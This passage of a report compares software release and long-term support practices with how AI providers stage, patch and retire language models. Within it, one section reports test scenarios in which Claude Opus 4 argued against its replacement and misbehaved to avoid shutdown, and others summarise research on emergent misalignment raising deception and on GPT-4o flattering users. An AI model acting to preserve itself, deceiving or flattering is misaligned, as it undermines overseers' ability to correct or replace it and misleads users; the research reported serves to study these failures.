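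CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later.

Releasing the update to even 1 percent of machines first would probably have exposed this fault within minutes, because the crashes were immediate, obvious and easy to count. CrowdStrike promised to send content files to a small group first, publish notes about them and let customers choose when and where to install them. According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company had added deployment stages and acceptance checks by August 6.

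System prompts and safety classifiers look like settings, and a provider can change them in minutes without touching the weights, so changes to them can easily skip a staged release. A deployer who pins a model snapshot still gets the new classifier, just as CrowdStrike customers who stayed on an older sensor still got the new content files. Prompt text caused the Grok failures and one of the three Claude Code faults.

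Some updates need a fast path. CrowdStrike had to respond to new attacks, and a provider may need to block a new jailbreak the same day. Ubuntu lets urgent security fixes skip its usual public testing, and the Launchpad note suggests that such fixes probably shouldn't be phased by default. But a fast path can still have a short first stage. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 1 conversation in 1,000 and a faulty update makes it block 1 in 100. A group with a million conversations a day has about 7,000 in ten minutes, so the number blocked in that time would rise from about 7 to about 70. Ten minutes would not reveal a fault that blocked only conversations with hints of self-harm, so the provider should also run the updated classifier on stored test conversations before releasing it to anyone.

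### People who don't know they are first

People usually defend releasing an update to a few users first, without announcing it, by arguing that somebody has to be first and that releasing to everyone at once would expose more people. This argument is convincing for crashes, because a crash shows up quickly and the affected user loses only an hour's work.

The case for releasing to a few users first is weaker for rare harms, because the first group must use the new model for much longer. In the earlier example, a full release and a release to a tenth of users both caused about 200 extra cases before the alarm. In the smaller release, all of those cases were among a tenth of the users, so each person's extra risk was ten times as high. Ubuntu spreads this risk by choosing a new group for every version of a package. An AI provider could do the same, but should not keep the same people on an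 unproven model for weeks just because that makes its statistics easier.

Whether staff already suspect a problem also matters. Releasing to a small group first is a precaution if tests and reviewers have found nothing wrong. But if some testers think the model seems off, as they did with GPT-4o, the provider is using the first users to investigate a concern it has not told them about. Those users should at least be told that they have an early version and how to leave it. Telling them might influence their ratings, but it would affect a classifier's results much less.

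Releasing an update to volunteers first solves the problem of consent but leaves out many of the people most at risk. Excluding users in distress from a randomly chosen first group has the same drawback. It protects them for a few days, but then they receive a model that nobody has observed with people like them.

Replay is the best first step for these conversations because it exposes no one to the new model, but it also requires users' permission. Even among users who gave permission, OpenAI excluded temporary chats, business accounts and everything sent through the API. Replay would therefore miss the counseling service's visitors, even though a change to the serving stack could reach them on the first day.

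## Can a model be frozen or supported for years?

A long-term support branch keeps the same base version of the software and receives small fixes. Ubuntu maintains its long-term support releases this way for at least five years. An AI provider can keep a snapshot's weights unchanged until it retires the model. Small fixes are harder to provide, because a change meant for one behavior of a model often alters others.

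### How long a snapshot lasts

The table shows the time from the date in a model's name, or from its launch, to its retirement. The API dates come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules, and the ChatGPT retirement date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that offers several companies' models. Its dates come from GitHub's launch notice (2026) and *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026).

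| Model | Where | From | To | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | OpenAI API | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic API | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic API | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
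| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic API | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GitHub Copilot | January 14, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | November 13, 2025 | March 11, 2026 | 4 months |

The two models from 2024 lasted about two years or more, while the API models from 2025 lasted only 12 to 16 months. Copilot offered GPT-5.2-Codex for 138 days, less time than Debian's 147-day freeze for version 13, although Copilot's code-review feature kept the model longer.

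Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, one about every eight weeks. If it had put Opus 4.7 through a freeze as long as Debian's, starting on the model's actual release date, customers would have received it on September 10, when two newer Opus models were already available. A provider whose competitors release models this often has a strong reason not to adopt such a long freeze.

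Microsoft makes retirement more predictable. When it launches a generally available model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, and refuses requests to extend it. But it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, saying that a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one when customers have to switch.

GitHub (2026) announced its first "long-term support" model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in March 2026 to give businesses the stability they need for security and safety reviews. The model launched on February 5, and GitHub promised to keep it in Copilot's business plans through February 4, 2027. A company that started its review on the day of the announcement had less than eleven months left. GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* has the year start at the announcement, which would add six weeks. GitHub promises only that the model will remain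 available, whereas Ubuntu's long-term support also includes fixes.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

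On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. It explained that it had improved the personality of later models and given users more control over tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million people.

The model's warmth was also an argument for removing it. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre thought GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. Terre saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If Terre is right, popularity is weak evidence that a model is worth keeping, just as it was weak evidence for releasing the April 2025 update.

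The argument applies much less to a company that uses GPT-4o to sort invoices. OpenAI has treated such customers differently, keeping the model in the API for eleven months after its final removal from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations on those plans can also turn on some older models in ChatGPT for a transition period.

### What saved weights preserve

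A provider can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep running them for customers, although it hopes to make past models available again someday.

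Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitment, including the value of old models to researchers and to users who prefer them. It also described a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the scenario left no other option, misbehaved to avoid being shut down.

Saved weights would let Anthropic investigate a complaint about a model it had already retired. A faithful test of the old chatbot would also require the old serving stack, but the commitment mentions only weights. Saved weights also do not help the counseling service, whose requests fail once the model is retired.

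### Why further training is not a backport

When Ubuntu backported a fix to sudo, it changed particular lines of code, and a reviewer could check that the rest stayed the same. Training a model further, by contrast, adjusts weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

A toy model shows how this causes side effects. Suppose a chatbot decides whether to give the crisis number by adding up weighted features of a message. The features are whether the message mentions self-harm, whether it expresses distress and whether it mentions work. A hint at self-harm is a = (1, 1, 0), and a complaint about a boss is b = (0, 1, 1). To make the chatbot give the number more readily in response to a, one step of training changes the weights w as follows:

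new w = w + ηa

η is the step size. The score for b then changes by η(a · b), where a · b is the number of features the two messages share. If η is 0.5, the score for a rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the score for b rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though b was not in the training data. The man who complained about his boss may now get the crisis number. The provider can prevent this by adding similar complaints to the training data, but it has to anticipate them. A real model has billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can list in advance everything that two messages share.

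Side effects can also reach subjects that seem unrelated. Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after they trained it on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence for making quick money. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, most strongly on a test of deception, where misaligned answers rose by 23 percentage points. Of 12 models with published weights, only two became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two. Stopping training early often helped, because in five of the seven affected runs the model had learned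 at least 90 percent of the coding task before broad misalignment appeared.

The newest replication is broader. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each kind, they measured how much of the remaining room for getting worse the model had used up:

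Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceived in 50 percent of cases before training and 75 percent afterward, Δ would be 0.5. Deception increased in all eight models, with average Δ ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The increase in Qwen3.8-27B may have been so small because the training method left much of that model's unusual design unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein had found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much the effect varies between runs.

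These experiments overstate the danger of an ordinary fix, because they mostly used deliberately bad examples and a provider would train on good ones. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same prompts, broad misbehavior hardly increased. But harmless training can also make a model less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5 percent, and Richter and colleagues made Llama 3 more toxic by training it on ordinary language tasks.

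A provider that fixes a model by training it therefore needs to test it about as thoroughly as it would a new release. A short test may not be enough. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. The models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions, but Domingues and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.18 toward discrimination in the same models.

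More training may not easily repair the damage either. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses emergent misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) controlled for response length in *An Emergent Mirage*. They also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data.

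### Training a new version to keep old answers

A provider can also replace the model and train the replacement to preserve what worked. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) developed an early method for this in *MUSCLE*, an Apple research project. For each of the old and new base models, they first trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. Then they trained a further "compatibility adapter" on the new base model. They pulled its probabilities toward those of the ordinary new version when it predicted the next token of the training text correctly, and toward the old version's when it didn't.

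This cut negative flips on a multiple-choice language test from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of questions for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, while accuracy rose from 72.9 to 79.5 percent. It had much less effect when the new model was far better than the old one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, negative flips on two multiple-choice tests fell by only 1 to 5 percent. On the language test, they rose slightly between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2.

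MUSCLE needs training text with known correct answers, which are easier to supply for a quiz than for a conversation about suicide. It could also pass the old model's biases on to the new one, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledged but did not study. If the old model flattered users, the provider would have to exclude the flattery from the answers it wanted to preserve.

Later work makes narrower changes. *Beyond Learning* (2026) uses model editing, which changes selected parts of a model directly, to restore an ability that an update has damaged. The method transplants parts of a model without retraining. It assumes that a task depends mainly on a few layers. The transplant could also disturb other tasks that depend on the same layers.

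*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the damage by allowing only one kind of change. It teaches a model that answers questions about images to decline unanswerable ones, and leaves its other answers unchanged. The researchers choose the threshold for declining by measuring how many previously correct answers the model would lose on a separate set of images. This is closer to a backport than ordinary training is, because the fix can go wrong only by withholding a good answer, although that may be the worst failure for a visitor in crisis.

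### Fixes outside the weights

Changes to a system prompt or classifier are quick to make and to undo. But the system prompt is part of every conversation, so a line added to fix one problem can affect unrelated conversations, as Anthropic's limits on reply length did in Claude Code. A classifier has narrower effects because it acts only on the messages it flags. It still blocks some harmless messages, and the model remains vulnerable to any attack the classifier misses.

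*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a distribution's security update. The vendor of a model sends customers a patch of 50 artificial tokens, which the customer's software places before every input. For a model with 7 billion weights, the patch is about 200,000 numbers. The vendor trains it first to make the old model imitate a safer model's replies, and then to make the old model favor those replies over its own. The weights never change, so a customer who removes the patch gets exactly the old model back.

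In tests of toxicity and gender bias, patched models did almost as well as the safer models, while an instruction such as "Generate safe responses" helped little. The patch is present in every conversation, so it could have side effects in any of them. Arif and colleagues checked that replies stayed fluent and, for the toxicity patch, that the model kept its general knowledge. A deployer would also want to know whether the patched model still recognizes hints of self-harm.

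Deployers have few ways to repair a hosted model's weights themselves. OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models shut down when their base model does.

### The case against long support

A frozen model keeps its known weaknesses. A jailbreak that works today will still work next year unless something outside the weights blocks it, and attackers have longer to find and share new ones. Users of an old model also miss later improvements, such as OpenAI's October 2025 retraining for conversations with people in distress. These are reasons to update only if the new model is safer for the purpose in question, which it may not be. Attacks with images, for example, succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o.

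Old models also take up computing capacity. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number, and that it retires old models to make room for new ones. Costs grow this way partly because a server must hold a model's weights in memory however few people use it. If a group of chips costs $20 an hour and can process 10,000 requests in that time, each answer costs 0.2 cents at full capacity but 20 cents when only 100 requests arrive in an hour.

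Customers can sometimes pay to keep a model. In some cases, OpenAI offers dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down. AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows private arrangements between customers and the model's developer. Under AWS's rules for older models, customers could also buy extended access at a price the developer set. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* puts the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Freexian's customers also pay for extra years of Debian, but their payment covers security fixes.

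A hospital or bank can reasonably object to the safety argument because it has tested the old model, knows some of its faults and has built safeguards around them, whereas the new model's faults are still unknown. Ubuntu reverts to old code after a bad update for the same reason. Frequent retirements also mean that reviews take up much of the time a model is available. If a safety review takes four months and a model is available for twelve, the deployer has eight months of approved use and must start reviewing the next model four months into that period. In its cloud for US government customers, Microsoft makes the replacement available for testing only about 30 days before it retires the old model.

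Closing an old model to new customers would partly address both concerns, because only customers who had already tested it could keep using it. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch, and AWS does it six months or 45 days before retiring a model. But both still retire the model on schedule, even if a customer hasn't finished reviewing the replacement.

### What a forced move costs

According to Tursio's own account in *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), the company built its software, which turns business questions into database queries, on GPT-4-32k in 2023. It had to switch models when OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-32k's shutdown for June 2025. Tursio moved to a preview of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon scheduled to shut down in July 2025, and then to GPT-4.1.

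With the original prompts, the software passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on the GPT-4.5 preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it often failed to sort results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". The GPT-4.5 preview sometimes added messages that the software couldn't interpret. Small failure rates matter here because each question triggers 33 model calls on average.

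Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. Passing the old tests did not prove the product was ready for other questions, so the team also wrote 110 new ones based on customers' real workloads. The first move took a couple of months, and the new procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own work, and its tests have much clearer right answers than a counseling conversation does. The team will also have to repeat the effort, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

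The tools for testing a replacement sometimes disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service to close on November 30, 2026, eleven days before GPT-5's shutdown. A deployer who kept a regression suite there had to move it before using it to choose a new model. Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default temperature setting, so tests that rely on temperature zero also need new code.

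### Open weights and missing maintainers

A deployer can avoid forced model changes by downloading a model with published weights and running it on its own machines. No one else can then retire the model or change its system prompt, and the deployer can keep old and new versions side by side for as long as it pays for the hardware. This is the closest equivalent to installing a stable release of Debian and choosing when to upgrade.

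The software that runs the model still needs security updates, and these may affect the model's replies. Microsoft states that its security patches for generally available models don't change their outputs. A deployer that runs the model on its own server would have to check for changes by running its test suite before and after each update.

Someone would also have to fix the model itself, as Debian's teams and later Freexian do for each stable release. Developers of open models mostly offer a newer model instead, so users have to migrate again. Arif and colleagues expect the original vendor to issue patches, but their method needs only the old model's weights and text from a safer model, so an outside maintainer could also issue them.

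Such a maintainer would collect reports of failures, train a patch, run a public regression suite and publish the results. It would have to repeat much of this for each version it supported, including popular fine-tuned copies, because a patch that works on one model may fail on another. Without a maintainer, the counseling service would have to find out about a new jailbreak on its own, write a prompt or classifier to block it and have the psychologist check that visitors in crisis still get the right answer.
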